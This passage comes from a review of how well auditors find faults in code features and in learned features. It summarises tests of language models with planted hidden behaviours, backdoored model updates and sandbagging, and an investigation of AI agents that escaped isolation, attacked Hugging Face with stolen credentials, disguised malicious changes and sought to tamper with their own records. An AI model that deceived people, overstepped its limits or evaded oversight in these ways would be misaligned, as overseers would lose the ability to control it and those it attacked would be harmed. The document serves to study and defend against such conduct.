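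*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) also found no clear benefit in a later experiment on a different task. People predicted demand for bicycles with a model whose workings they either could or couldn't see. Their average error was 108.75 with the visible model and 115.90 with the hidden one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

These participants were using a model, whereas an auditor looks for its faults. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acted as auditors when they designed the test. They read the weights, saw that the model valued extra bathrooms too highly, and chose apartments that would expose the problem. They note that this would have been harder with a model they couldn't read. A readable model can therefore help someone find mistakes even if it doesn't help someone estimate a price.

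### What readers get wrong about code

The main argument for code features assumes that people who read a function will know what it does. Zi, Li and colleagues tested this in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025) with 32 students who had taken one programming course. Each student worked on five short problems. For each problem, they read a description of what a function should do and predicted the correct output for three inputs. They then read a function written by Code Llama, an older language model, and predicted what it would actually return for the same inputs. Half of the functions were faulty.

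One problem, for example, required a function that reverses the letters of each word in a list and then sorts the list. A faulty version reversed each word again after sorting. Given "cat" and "dog", the function should return "god" and "tac", but the faulty version returns "dog" and "cat".

The students predicted all three outputs of the code correctly in only 32.5 percent of cases. Even when they had understood the description, they got the code wrong 58 percent of the time. Zi and colleagues had warned them that the code might contain bugs, but 29 of the 32 students at least once gave the same answer for the code as for the description when the code did something else. Only three said they had assumed the code was right.

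An experienced auditor would do better, since 18 of the students reported that they didn't know some of the Python language features in the code. The more general risk is that a reader who has been told what a function does will see what they expect, and every code feature with a comment creates that risk. The experiment found no clear effect from comments within the code or from loops and similar structures, but it was too small to rule out an effect.

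Names can also mislead professionals. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, Avidan and Feitelson asked nine developers to work out what six functions from real software did. The developers saw either the original variable names or single letters. For three of the functions, the original names gave no significant advantage because they were poor or even misleading. According to *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021), some were worse than meaningless letters, although the programmers who chose them presumably didn't mean to mislead.

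An auditor who ignores the comments in a code feature can still be influenced by its variable names. *How Developers Choose Names* (2021) cites a study in which experienced developers preferred to rely on variable names rather than comments. A simple check would be to replace the names with letters and see whether a reader's account of the function changes. If it does, the original account relied partly on the names.

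In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) studied how a reader's part in writing code affects their understanding of it. They asked 35 students, academics and software developers to write one short Java function alone and another with a language model's help. The participants then searched both functions, and a third they hadn't seen before, for errors the researchers had inserted. Each function contained four or five errors, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and the participants couldn't run the code.

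| Function | Errors found | Marks that were wrong | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the reader alone | 88.5% | 2.4% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with a language model | 80.0% | 3.4% | 2 min 33 s |
| Not seen before | 66.9% | 12.7% | 4 min 8 s |

Memory explains part of the difference. Participants said they remembered the original code for 59 percent of the errors they found in their own functions, compared with 34 percent for functions written with a language model. These results don't show whether code by language models is harder to read than code by people, because a language model had also written two of the three unseen functions. One participant said human code was easier to understand and gave the unseen function as an example, but a language model had written it.

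Someone auditing generated features is also reading code they haven't seen before. At about four minutes per function, reading LeaPR's 1,000 chess features would take 69 hours. The chess functions are probably longer, so the earlier estimate of 167 hours may be more accurate. If the error rate were the same, the auditor would miss a third of the mistakes. An auditor who can run the functions on test positions should do better.

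Participants had some idea of how well they understood their code. Among functions they had written, alone or with help, each extra point of self-rated understanding (out of 5) was associated with about 20 percent less time per error found. But 18 of the 33 people who gave ratings said they understood both functions equally well.

These experiments largely didn't test how the length of code affects understanding. All three used single functions, so they don't show how accuracy changes when someone has to read hundreds of them.

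### A fair comparison between the two kinds

None of these experiments gave the same people a learned feature and a code feature for the same task. Their scores can't be compared either, because the tasks and the readers differed. The students who read Code Llama's functions had to get three exact outputs right, which is almost impossible by guessing, whereas someone who clicks at random on a photograph gets an average location score of about 50. The readers ranged from beginners at one university to AI experts at one organisation.

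The features that Dugan and colleagues matched to regular expressions would allow a fairer test. One group could read the regular expression `\bthorough\b`, and another could see the learned feature's description and the passages that activate it most. Both would then predict which new passages activate the feature, including near misses such as "thoroughly". If each person saw some features in one form and some in the other, differences in ability between people would mostly cancel out.

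Such a test would still favour code, because its features are the easiest to write as short patterns. For the attention features that Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues translated, the code group might have to read 100 rules while the other group read a sentence and a few examples. The sentence might leave out exceptions that the rules include, so the test would need to measure both how long people took and how often they got the exceptions right.

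## Tests in which auditors look for a planted fault

People can understand a feature well and still overlook a fault, and nobody knows how many faults a real model has. Researchers therefore plant a fault in a program or a network and ask auditors, who don't know what the fault is, to find it. The share of planted faults that the auditors find is the detection rate.

A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, the share of sound programs or models that auditors call faulty. Suppose 10 of 100 chess features contain planted errors. An auditor who rejects all 100 has a perfect detection rate but hasn't learned which features are faulty. An auditor who finds nine of the errors with a 5 percent false-alarm rate rejects about 14 features, roughly two thirds of which are faulty.

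### Vegetation in photographs of birds

The closest thing to such a test of LeaPR's code features is the experiment with the forest that classifies birds. Its photographs come from Waterbirds, a public dataset in which the background usually matches the type of bird, but some land birds appear over water and some water birds over land. A model that relies on the background does badly on the mismatched pictures, which is why the forest's accuracy on land birds fell from 100 percent over land to 84 percent over water.

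To find out why, Poesia and Sampaio ranked the features by SHAP value for the first image of a land bird over water that the forest got wrong.

| What the comment says the feature measures | SHAP value |
|---|---|
| Colourfulness of the centre of the picture | 0.044 |
| Blue compared with green in the centre ("vegetation") | 0.042 |
| Share of centre pixels that are distinctly green ("vegetation patches") | 0.030 |

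Two of the three comments name vegetation, which doesn't belong in a description of a bird. An advantage of code features is that a reader could become suspicious from these comments alone, without extracting features or running another experiment.

The case is a weak test of auditing, though. It shows only one photograph, and Poesia and Sampaio knew about the shortcut before they looked, because researchers use Waterbirds to study this problem. They had no model without the shortcut for comparison, so they could not measure a false-alarm rate.

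The code is also less clear than its comments suggest. All three features measure the centre of the picture, where one would expect the bird to be, and a comment on another of the forest's features calls the colour of that region a "bird color cue". Counting green pixels there can't distinguish a green bird from a brown bird in front of a bush, so the word "vegetation" is a guess by the language model that wrote the feature. An auditor could test that guess by placing the same bird on several backgrounds and seeing whether the feature and the prediction change.

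### Bugs planted in ordinary code

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 faults in 12 ordinary programs of 75 to 528 lines and recruited 29 developers to review them. The developers could run the programs and their tests, and those working without help found a median of 50 percent of the faults in a program.

That figure covers both bugs and other faults. Most of the planted faults made the code harder to maintain but didn't make it give wrong answers. They included duplicated code and documentation that didn't match the program, which is the same fault as a false comment on a code feature.

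Some developers started from a review by GPT-4, which had found an average of 42 percent of the planted faults. They also found a median of 50 percent. They kept 89 percent of the points GPT-4 had raised and mostly looked at the lines it had mentioned. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the developers' behaviour still suggests that an auditor who receives a list of suspicious features may not look hard at the others.

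Current language models are much better at reviewing short programs. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, tested six of them, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on 1,036 short Python and Java programs. The models had to decide whether each program met its written requirement. They accepted about 1 percent of the 612 buggy programs. When they also had to explain a rejection and propose a repair, 99.5 percent of their explanations of real bugs pointed to the planted defect, according to other language models acting as judges. The repairs passed the available tests 93.1 percent of the time.

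The models' false-alarm rate first appeared to be 10.6 percent when they gave only a verdict, and 16.0 percent when they also gave an explanation and a repair. Farrag then examined the programs that were labeled correct but that the models had rejected, and found that many were defective. Some, for example, failed on negative numbers or on numbers too large for the program to store. With corrected labels, the rates fell to 3.7 and 5.9 percent.

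The correction may make the models look better than they are, because Farrag searched mainly among programs they had rejected. It still shows a weakness of any planted-fault test. The "sound" examples can contain faults that nobody planted, and if an auditor finds one, it is counted as a false alarm.

### From short programs to sets of code features

Like Farrag's programs, a code feature is a short function, and its comment can serve as its requirement. If the rates carried over, which nobody has tested, a language model reviewing 1,000 sound chess features would wrongly reject about 59 of them. A person could check those in about ten hours at ten minutes each, compared with the 167 hours estimated earlier for reading all the features.

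A review that compares code with its stated purpose can catch a false comment but not a shortcut. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a small experiment in which Claude reviewed five functions with textbook errors, such as a wrong leap-year rule, and found all five errors in every run. Other functions broke a convention of their field that the code didn't mention. Detection rates for those ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the function and the model. One of these functions used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values. In all five runs, Claude questioned whether the inputs were sorted and then declared the function correct.

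Detection also becomes harder when there is more code to search, although the tests below differ in other ways too.

| Test | Code to review | Reviewer | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farrag | One short program and its requirement | Six language models | About 99% of planted bugs |
| Tufano and colleagues | One program of 75 to 528 lines | Developers without help | Median of 50% of planted faults |
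| CRBugBench | A change to a large project, typically about 190 lines | Best agent tested | 71.9% of the real bugs |
| PROBE | A whole code repository | Best of ten models | 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers fixed |

The two lower rows concern real bugs. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built CRBugBench, described in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, from bugs that people had confirmed, and traced each one to the change that introduced it. The agents weren't told that a change contained a bug, and they received credit only if the bug appeared among their five most serious comments. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, did worse when a bug depended on code elsewhere in the project, and much worse on 800 changes from one company's private code. Yang and colleagues also describe cases of agents trusting misleading comments.

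In *PROBE* (2026), language models searched whole repositories for bugs. Most of the bugs they reported were real, but they were usually not the ones that maintainers had fixed. The models' low rate of finding the fixed bugs therefore partly reflects a difference in which bugs the models and the maintainers noticed.

Reviewers can check LeaPR's features one at a time, but not the forest that combines them. Nobody appears to have planted a fault in the trees of such a forest and asked reviewers to find it.

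### Hidden behaviours in language models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted faults in networks on a larger scale. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is giving false citations when someone asks for sources on AI safety, and another is favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. All 56 versions had further training that made them less likely to admit to their behaviour.

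The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most settings it had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, or 896 times per set. The table gives some of the success rates.

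| Tool in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues many passages of plain text | 58.0% |
| Model writes what the user might say next, from many prompts | 53.2% |
| Model completes many replies that someone else began | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations that another auditing agent held | 30.9% |
| Changes to activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

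The three best tools don't use the model's internals. In each, a second language model wrote varied prompts and returned all the answers to the agent. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

Sparse autoencoders helped little with any type of model. The tool listed the features that were most active while the model read 50 general questions, after another language model had filtered out incoherent groups. The agent couldn't choose a topic and see which features it activated, so it might miss a behaviour that appears only in discussions of, say, animal welfare. The test also used ready-made autoencoders for the original Llama. In Dugan and colleagues' work on detecting AI-written text, retraining autoencoders on relevant texts improved the detector, so this test may understate what sparse autoencoders can do.

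How the researchers trained a behaviour into a model mattered as much as the tools. Models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than those that learned it from example conversations. On the easiest quarter of the models, the five tools that use the models' internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. Where the training against confessing was stronger, the same tools lowered the average success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. On the hardest quarter, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

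### When good evidence doesn't lead to an answer

Sheshadri and colleagues developed the tools by checking whether their output contained clues to the hidden behaviour. Even when the output contained clues, the agent often failed to find the behaviour. They give three explanations for this.

In two thirds of the runs where the agent had a tool for prompting the model to continue plain text, the agent never used it.

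Some tools also distracted the agent. When it read summaries of another auditor's conversations, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did without them, and it missed behaviours it would normally have found. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those.

The hardest step was getting from a clue to the right hypothesis. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers and presenting it as a full solution. The sparse autoencoder produced a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for faked solutions. The agent also misread clues that didn't come from learned features. Another model became steadily more enthusiastic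 during a conversation, and the agent mistook a plain-English summary of this behavior for evidence of flattery.

A sparse autoencoder made a large difference with one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. The agent discovered this bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. Features related to AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy, and the answers revealed the bias. Defenders of sparse autoencoders say people should use them this way, as a source of ideas to test. With each of two of the prompting tools, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on this model.

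These rankings are already out of date. *Introspection Adapters* (2026), released two months after AuditBench, describes small sets of added weights that make a model report what it has learned. The same kind of agent did substantially better with these adapters than with any earlier tool. Using them requires access to the model's weights, but the auditor reads the model's own description of its behaviour, which may be wrong, rather than its features.

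### Human teams in an auditing game

In an auditing game that Anthropic ran in 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, including teams with access to the model's internals, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. In another game that year, chat access alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

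The contrast with AuditBench is encouraging for learned features, but it has several possible causes. The teams were made up of people rather than a small language model. They all looked for the same fault, which may have been easier to find than many of AuditBench's 14. A team with several sources of evidence may also have succeeded without the learned features. Repeating the game with the same people would not help because they now know the answer, which is the main reason Sheshadri and colleagues used an agent.

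### Reviewing a change in weights like a change in code

A programmer reviewing a change to a program sees only the lines that changed and a note explaining the change's purpose. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tried something similar with networks. In the study's scenario, a team has a small language model it trusts and receives an update, a version that a supplier has trained further. The team wants to know whether the update does anything the team didn't request.

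The danger is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret phrase. Ordinary testing misses it unless a tester happens to use the phrase, but the weights that produce it are always in the model. In the main test, the backdoor made the model write code that sent web requests to the wrong address.

A script compares the weights before and after the update and writes a one-page summary with 80 rows. For half of the rows, it takes a token x from some example answers and calculates

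d = M₁(x) − M₀(x)

where M₀(x) and M₁(x) are what the neurons in the model's last layer add to its internal state before and after the update. The difference d is a direction in the space of activations. Multiplying it by the vector that the model uses to score each possible next token shows which tokens the update makes more likely at that point. The script lists the five that rise most.

Every web address in the examples ends in "test". A row in one summary shows that where the model is about to write this ending, the update favours "invalid". The score for "invalid" is 9.0 standard deviations above the average for all tokens, while the highest score for a random direction is typically about 4.7. Harmless updates also produce large scores, so a reader can't identify a backdoor from the size alone and has to notice that one address ending is replacing another.

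GPT-6 Astra read each summary along with six example tasks and a brief stating the update's purpose. The model listed up to three findings and estimated the probability that the update made a security-relevant change the brief didn't cover. Bulut counted an update as flagged if the estimate was above 50 percent. Bulut finalized the method and success criteria before building the test set.

| Measure | Required | Result |
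|---|---|---|
| Backdoored updates flagged | At least 75% | 40 of 47 (85%) |
| Backdoor described correctly | At least 34 of 47 | 40 of 47 |
| Clean updates flagged | At most 9 of 320 | 7 of 320 (2.2%) |
| Fall in the share flagged when the rows that show the backdoor are missing, compared with other rows | At least 50 points | 87 points |

All the criteria were met. The last one shows that the verdicts depended on the evidence. GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the 47 backdoored updates when the revealing rows were removed, but flagged 41 when the same number of other rows were removed. The verdicts also depended on the brief, since GPT-6 Astra flagged only one of the 47 when the brief said that the team wanted this change of address.

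Because backdoors are presumably rare, even a false-alarm rate of 2.2 percent could make most flags wrong. If one update in 100 had this backdoor, 10,000 updates would include 100 backdoored ones and 9,900 clean ones. About 85 of the backdoored updates and 217 of the clean ones would be flagged, so only 28 percent of the flags would be right. The flags would still help in choosing which updates to examine more closely.

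### Where the weight summaries fail

Bulut designed the summary with one kind of backdoor in mind, and it worked much less well on some others.

| Planted change | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Requests go to a new kind of address | 14 of 16 |
| Requests go to a look-alike address | 11 of 16 |
| Code sends an extra request | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the address changes | 0 of 12 |
| Harmful changes that another language model proposed | 2 of 16 |
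| Original backdoor, in an adapter | 0 of 48 |

An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour without changing the original weights. Half of the summary covers last-layer neurons. The adapters in this test didn't alter those neurons, so that half was empty.

Running the model worked better. In a simple comparison, the original and updated models processed the six example tasks without the secret phrase, and a script listed the tokens that the update had made more likely. From these lists, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored full updates and 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters. Only the advantage on adapters was too large to be chance.

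It is also unclear how much the language model contributed. Using the same summaries, a short script that looked for new words in web addresses flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored updates, although it raised 26 false alarms, compared with GPT-6 Astra's 7. Across all the conditions in the main comparison, the difference between the script and the model was not statistically significant. Most of the work was turning millions of changed weights into a readable page. Bulut didn't test an attacker who knew about the method.

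In an earlier experiment by Bulut, a language model that could analyse the raw weights detected backdoors far more reliably when it could compare a backdoored update with a clean one. Given 17 such pairs, it picked out the backdoored update every time. When it judged updates one at a time, it flagged only 2 of 17. It often noticed the changed output but didn't call it a backdoor. AuditBench's agent similarly had good clues but drew no conclusion from them.

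Bulut also reports a separate test on larger models, in which the auditors could inspect the weights and run the model. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73 percent of 114 models with planted backdoors, and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56 percent. Of 103 untouched models, GPT-6 Astra flagged one and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged two. But GPT-6 Astra gave no verdict on the other 102, so its single false alarm doesn't show that it can recognise a sound model.

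### Comparing the designs

The tests differ in what the researchers planted and in what they counted as finding it, so the 99 percent for code can't be compared directly with the 58 and 85 percent for learned features.

| Test | Planted fault | Sound examples | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeaPR's bird forest | Backgrounds that match the type of bird | None | Researchers recognised a shortcut they knew about |
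| Farrag's code reviews | A bug in a short program | 424 programs | The model rejected the program |
| AuditBench | One of 14 behaviours | None | One of ten guesses was right |
| Bulut's weight reviews | Web requests to the wrong address | 320 updates | The model gave a probability above 50 percent |

A reviewer looking for a small bug in a short program has little code to search and a statement of what the program should do. AuditBench's agent had no such statement and had to search everything a model with 70 billion parameters might say. Being allowed ten guesses made success easier, and the test could not measure false alarms because every model had a planted behaviour. An agent that always guessed the same ten common faults might score fairly well. Bulut's reviewer had a brief and a change to examine, as a code reviewer does, but the brief hinted at the fault by specifically saying that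 the update should not change where requests go.

Comparisons within a single study are safer, because the faults and the reviewers stay the same. In AuditBench, the best ways of prompting a model revealed more than any of the original tools for examining its internals. In Bulut's test, the same reviewer found more backdoors when someone had run the model than when given the weights alone. For short programs, running the code added little to reading it. When Farrag showed the reviewers what each program returned for the examples in its requirement, false alarms fell by 1.5 percentage points, or by 0.4 with the corrected labels, which could be chance. Reading was nearly enough for short code with a clear purpose, but for networks it worked best as a supplement to testing.

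None of this settles whether a shortcut is easier to find in learned features or in code features. To find out, researchers could train two models, a forest that uses code features and a neural network, on a new dataset of photographs in which the background reveals the correct label. They could train a second pair on photographs in which it doesn't. Auditors who didn't know which models had the shortcut would then examine all four, and the researchers could count both the faults found and the false alarms.

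## Evidence from systems in use

Unlike researchers who plant a fault, people who inspect a working system don't know what there is to find, and they usually see only the parts that its owner shows them. Reports of such inspections are an unrepresentative sample, because journalists and researchers mostly write about systems that are famous or have failed. The reports also lack a comparison group. When an auditor finds an unfair feature in a readable model, nobody knows whether the same auditor would have found it in a neural network doing the same job. Case reports can therefore show what inspectors are able to find and what hinders them, but they can't provide a detection rate for either kind of feature.

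The social network X comes closest to providing a comparison, because its developers replaced features designed by engineers with learned ones and published code before and after the change.

### X's ranking code in 2023

In March 2023 Twitter (now X) published part of the code that chooses posts for users' feeds. A machine learning model predicted how likely a user was to like, retweet or reply to a post, among other actions. A formula then multiplied each probability by a fixed weight and added up the results. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's research centre CSMaP, gives the weights that a former Facebook data scientist found in the documentation. A like counted as half a retweet, a reply as 27 retweets, and a reply with an answer from the post's author as 75.

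Twitter later replaced these weights. In the new version, a reply counted as much as 13.5 retweets, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. The table applies the old and new weights to two invented posts, using only likes, retweets and replies.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a retweet | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts 27 | Score if a reply counts 13.5 |
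|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 2% | 1% | 0.340 | 0.205 |
| Post B | 30% | 5% | 0.2% | 0.254 | 0.227 |

The predictions are the same in both cases, but post A ranks first under the old weight and post B under the new one. Anyone with the list of weights can work this out, but without it, even someone who understood the predictions perfectly could not tell which post ranks first.

Readers of the code still disagreed about what it did. The blog post *Twitter’s Recommendation Algorithm* quotes someone who found a boost of 30 for a like, 20 for a retweet and 1 for a reply, and concluded that replies hardly matter. A second set of numbers was also visible. The two sets probably belong to different stages of the system, since Twitter first gathered candidate posts and then ranked them. A reader who finds a number has to trace where the program uses it before drawing a conclusion.

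The same blog post quotes a reader who noticed the terms `author_is_elon`, `author_is_republican` and `author_is_democrat`, and took them as evidence that the code treats these authors differently. The names show that the software could tell the groups apart, but not that the ranking depended on it, because a company might also label groups to monitor how its changes affect them. Twitter removed the terms from the public code, which doesn't settle what the running system did, but the names had at least given people a specific question to ask about it.

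According to CSMaP, the release left out key parameters, sets of features, the model's own weights and the data. *Elon Musk’s open-source Twitter code is ‘completely dishonest’ and akin to misinformation* (Robison, 2023) reported the same complaint from critics two days after the release. Outsiders could see how much weight the ranking gave a predicted reply, but not what led the model to predict one.

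### The learned ranker of January 2026

On 20 January 2026 X published the code of a new system. Its documentation, *x-algorithm* by X's sister company xAI, states that the developers removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A transformer based on xAI's language model Grok uses a user's history of likes, replies and other actions to predict what the user will do with each new post.

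PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, examined the release. The transformer predicted 15 kinds of action, including blocking the author and reporting the post, and a formula again combined the predictions using weights. Some handwritten rules remained, including one that lowered the score of an author who had already appeared in the feed and others that removed old posts and posts from blocked accounts. X did not release the values of the weights, the training data or the trained model.

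Elon Musk, who owns X, presented the release as a victory for transparency. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that Musk admitted the algorithm was "dumb" but argued that people could now watch X improve it, and that no other social media company allowed this. Engadget agrees that no other major network had published parts of its recommendation code. X said it withheld the weights for security reasons.

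Researchers interviewed by Engadget criticized the code. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called it "redacted" and said it gave only the pretence that outsiders could audit the system. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social networks at the University of Graz, pointed out that nobody could run the code without the trained model. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted to see the training data, because a model can learn a bias from its data regardless of the code around it.

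Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* (2026), a comment from a German media research institute, describes one way this could happen. If angry posts attract more replies, and populists write more angry posts, a reply-prediction model will favour populists without being instructed to. The comment is an argument, not a measurement of X's feed, but nobody could find the fault it describes by searching the new code for a term like `author_is_republican`.

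### Learned features or withheld information

Thickstun also said that X was shifting its decisions to neural networks that even its own engineers don't understand. This complaint is about learned features, while most of the others are about information that X chose to withhold.

The weights on the predicted actions are single numbers, one for each kind of action, and a person could read them in a minute. X could have published them even though it uses a transformer. An auditor would learn little from reading the millions of numbers in the trained model and its data, but with access to the model could test it, for instance by giving it the same user history with two posts that differ only in their politics. Even if X published everything, the auditor would still have no readable account of why the model predicts a reply.

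Both the old and new systems put a readable formula on top of a machine learning model that outsiders couldn't inspect, so the change of system also matters less than it first seems. Lazzaroni told Engadget that the old system calculated a score from the actual numbers of likes, shares and replies, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* describes the 2023 formula as a weighting of predicted actions. The 2026 version replaced the model's designed inputs with learned ones and, separately, hid the formula's weights.

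X's later releases support this distinction. In May 2026 the developers added code for advertisements and a version of the system that outsiders could run. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that in July Musk promised to publish X's entire code after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to check that the running system matches it. Another release followed on 13 August. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a TechCrunch report that the code was now 10 to 15 times larger and included the weights. Keith Coleman, an X executive, said that people outside the company could run the ranker.

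| | March 2023 | January 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the ranker works from | Features that engineers designed | Features learned from users' histories | Features learned from users' histories |
| Weights on predicted actions | Published | Withheld | Published |
| Ranker that outsiders can run | No | No | Yes, according to X |

X restored the weights without returning to designed features, so its use of learned features can't have been the reason for withholding them. The Knight First Amendment Institute had already argued in 2023 that the risk of gaming does not in principle justify keeping a ranking system secret.

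The formula is longer now than it was in 2023. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about the current code, counts about sixty predictions, each with its own weight. A reader can still check the addition, but the longer list is harder to understand.

Several Slashdot commenters pointed out that outsiders can't tell whether X runs the code it publishes, a problem that applies to both kinds of feature. The reviewers Musk promised could check this if X gave them enough access. Bell reports in *X is testing a tool* (2026) that X also began testing a tool that lets users check whether it has restricted their posts. The tool gives users some evidence about the running system, but the evidence comes from X.

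### Regular expressions in METR's investigation

In the second case the investigators wrote the code features themselves. In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) how three researchers examined the incident at OpenAI's offices over six days.

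The agents had used a software storage system as a message board, and it held 1,200,597 entries from them. To sort these, the researchers worked with AI agents to design regular expressions, the short text patterns that Dugan and colleagues used to imitate learned features. The agents' messages began with "zz", usually followed by a word for the type of message. One pattern for coordination was:

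`^zzHOLD(?:_|[0-9]|$)`

It matches an entry that starts with "zzHOLD" followed by an underscore, a digit or nothing. An entry that starts with "zzHOLDER" doesn't match.

| Category | Entries |
|---|---|
| Pieces of files | 1,048,169 |
| Information or ideas | 37,597 |
| Questions or requests | 19,327 |
| Results | 6,753 |
| Coordination | 3,854 |
| Automated logs | 3,146 |
| Uncategorised | 81,751 |

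Only 7 percent of all entries remained uncategorised, but that is more than half of the entries not identified as pieces of files. METR looked at some of them and thought most were file pieces the patterns had missed. The researchers left them uncategorised rather than add looser patterns that might have miscategorised them.

Because METR printed the patterns, anyone can look for mistakes in them without access to the messages. For example, the pattern for short questions, `^zzQ(?:_|[A-Z0-9])`, would also match a message that begins with "zzQUIT". Finding out how often this happened would require the messages.

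METR did not fully use this advantage. AI agents wrote the details of most of the few dozen short patterns, and the researchers, who had six days for all their work, did not have time to inspect each one closely. They checked samples of the sorted messages instead, and say they are not fully confident that the patterns work as designed.

### Why METR also needed language models

Kumar and colleagues, who developed the rule-writing system CLIPPER, cite METR's regular expressions as a practical use of interpretable classifiers. They say it was undesirable to have AI agents classify the messages directly, because METR had found such agents to be biased. METR does report the bias, but doesn't give it as the reason for using regular expressions. It relied heavily on language models as classifiers in other parts of the investigation.

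The bias appeared when GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, summarised the agents' actions. METR found that Sol often took the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and worried that its summaries were "overly charitable". In one case an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described it as something harmless. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers had a second Sol agent review the case, it suggested that the first summary might have been too harsh. Sol was also one of the models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had lied in its analysis.

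A language model's definition of a category can be hard to determine too. Sol's search found that at least 20 percent of agents were interested in tampering with their own records, while earlier searches with looser criteria found around 50 percent. METR thinks that Sol interpreted the question narrowly, but had to infer this from the results, whereas the researchers could have read the definition directly in a regular expression.

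The researchers could not have answered that question with regular expressions, however, because an agent can express an interest in tampering in many ways. The patterns for message types worked as well as they did because the agents labelled their own messages. The wording alone was not enough to identify which project a message belonged to, so METR used another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to classify each message in context. Terra was so unreliable at distinguishing two of the categories that the researchers merged them.

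Simple patterns also did badly when the agents had no consistent convention. METR looked for messages from "trip-wires", which agents had set up to report what happened after they submitted their work. The patterns matched 351 messages, most of which METR expects were false positives. Its pattern for messages addressed to a particular agent was so strict that it probably missed many.

The most useful pattern may have been the simplest, the message board's address followed by "zz". OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which turned out to contain only around 30 percent of the relevant activity. It later searched for every transcript containing this pattern and found 1,196. METR then took 100 random messages and looked for their authors in the combined set of about 1,300 transcripts. It found the exact action that produced 93 of them and a likely author for another six.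 The search rule was clear enough for METR to know what it had been given, and the random sample showed that the rule had missed little.

### A scheduling rule for Google's data centres

Google had to choose between a code feature and a learned policy to help assign jobs to machines in its data centres. A program written by AlphaEvolve helps make these assignments. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to write programs, tests them and develops the best ones further. A poor assignment can use up a machine's processors while much of its memory is still free, which wastes that memory.

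The rule in Google DeepMind's white paper gives each machine a score:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processing power that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. The job goes to the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 8 cores and 16 gigabytes free, c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. On a machine with 5 cores and 32 gigabytes free, c is 0.8, m is 0.25 and the score is about −4.6. The job therefore goes to the first machine. On the second, it would have left one core and 24 gigabytes free, a combination that few jobs could use.

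Google reports that the rule recovers an average of 0.7 percent of its worldwide computing resources. It chose the rule over a policy learned by a neural network because the rule performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy.

An engineer can see from the formula that the last two terms penalise an imbalance between processors and memory, and that the rule would divide by zero for a job that needs no memory, unless other code prevents it. The published code calls c `cpu_residual`, although a residual is normally what is left over and c is the share that the job takes. Someone who trusted the name would misread the rule, as in the experiments on variable names, but could correct the mistake by reading the line that defines c.

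Google measured the 0.7 percent by simulating its data centres and then running the rule in them, and reading the formula would not have revealed it. The white paper gives no figures for the learned policy and no examples of bugs that engineers found more easily in the code, so the claim about debugging is supported only by Google's statement. This case also favours code, because the rule is one line of arithmetic on two inputs that are already meaningful.

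### Welfare scoring in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

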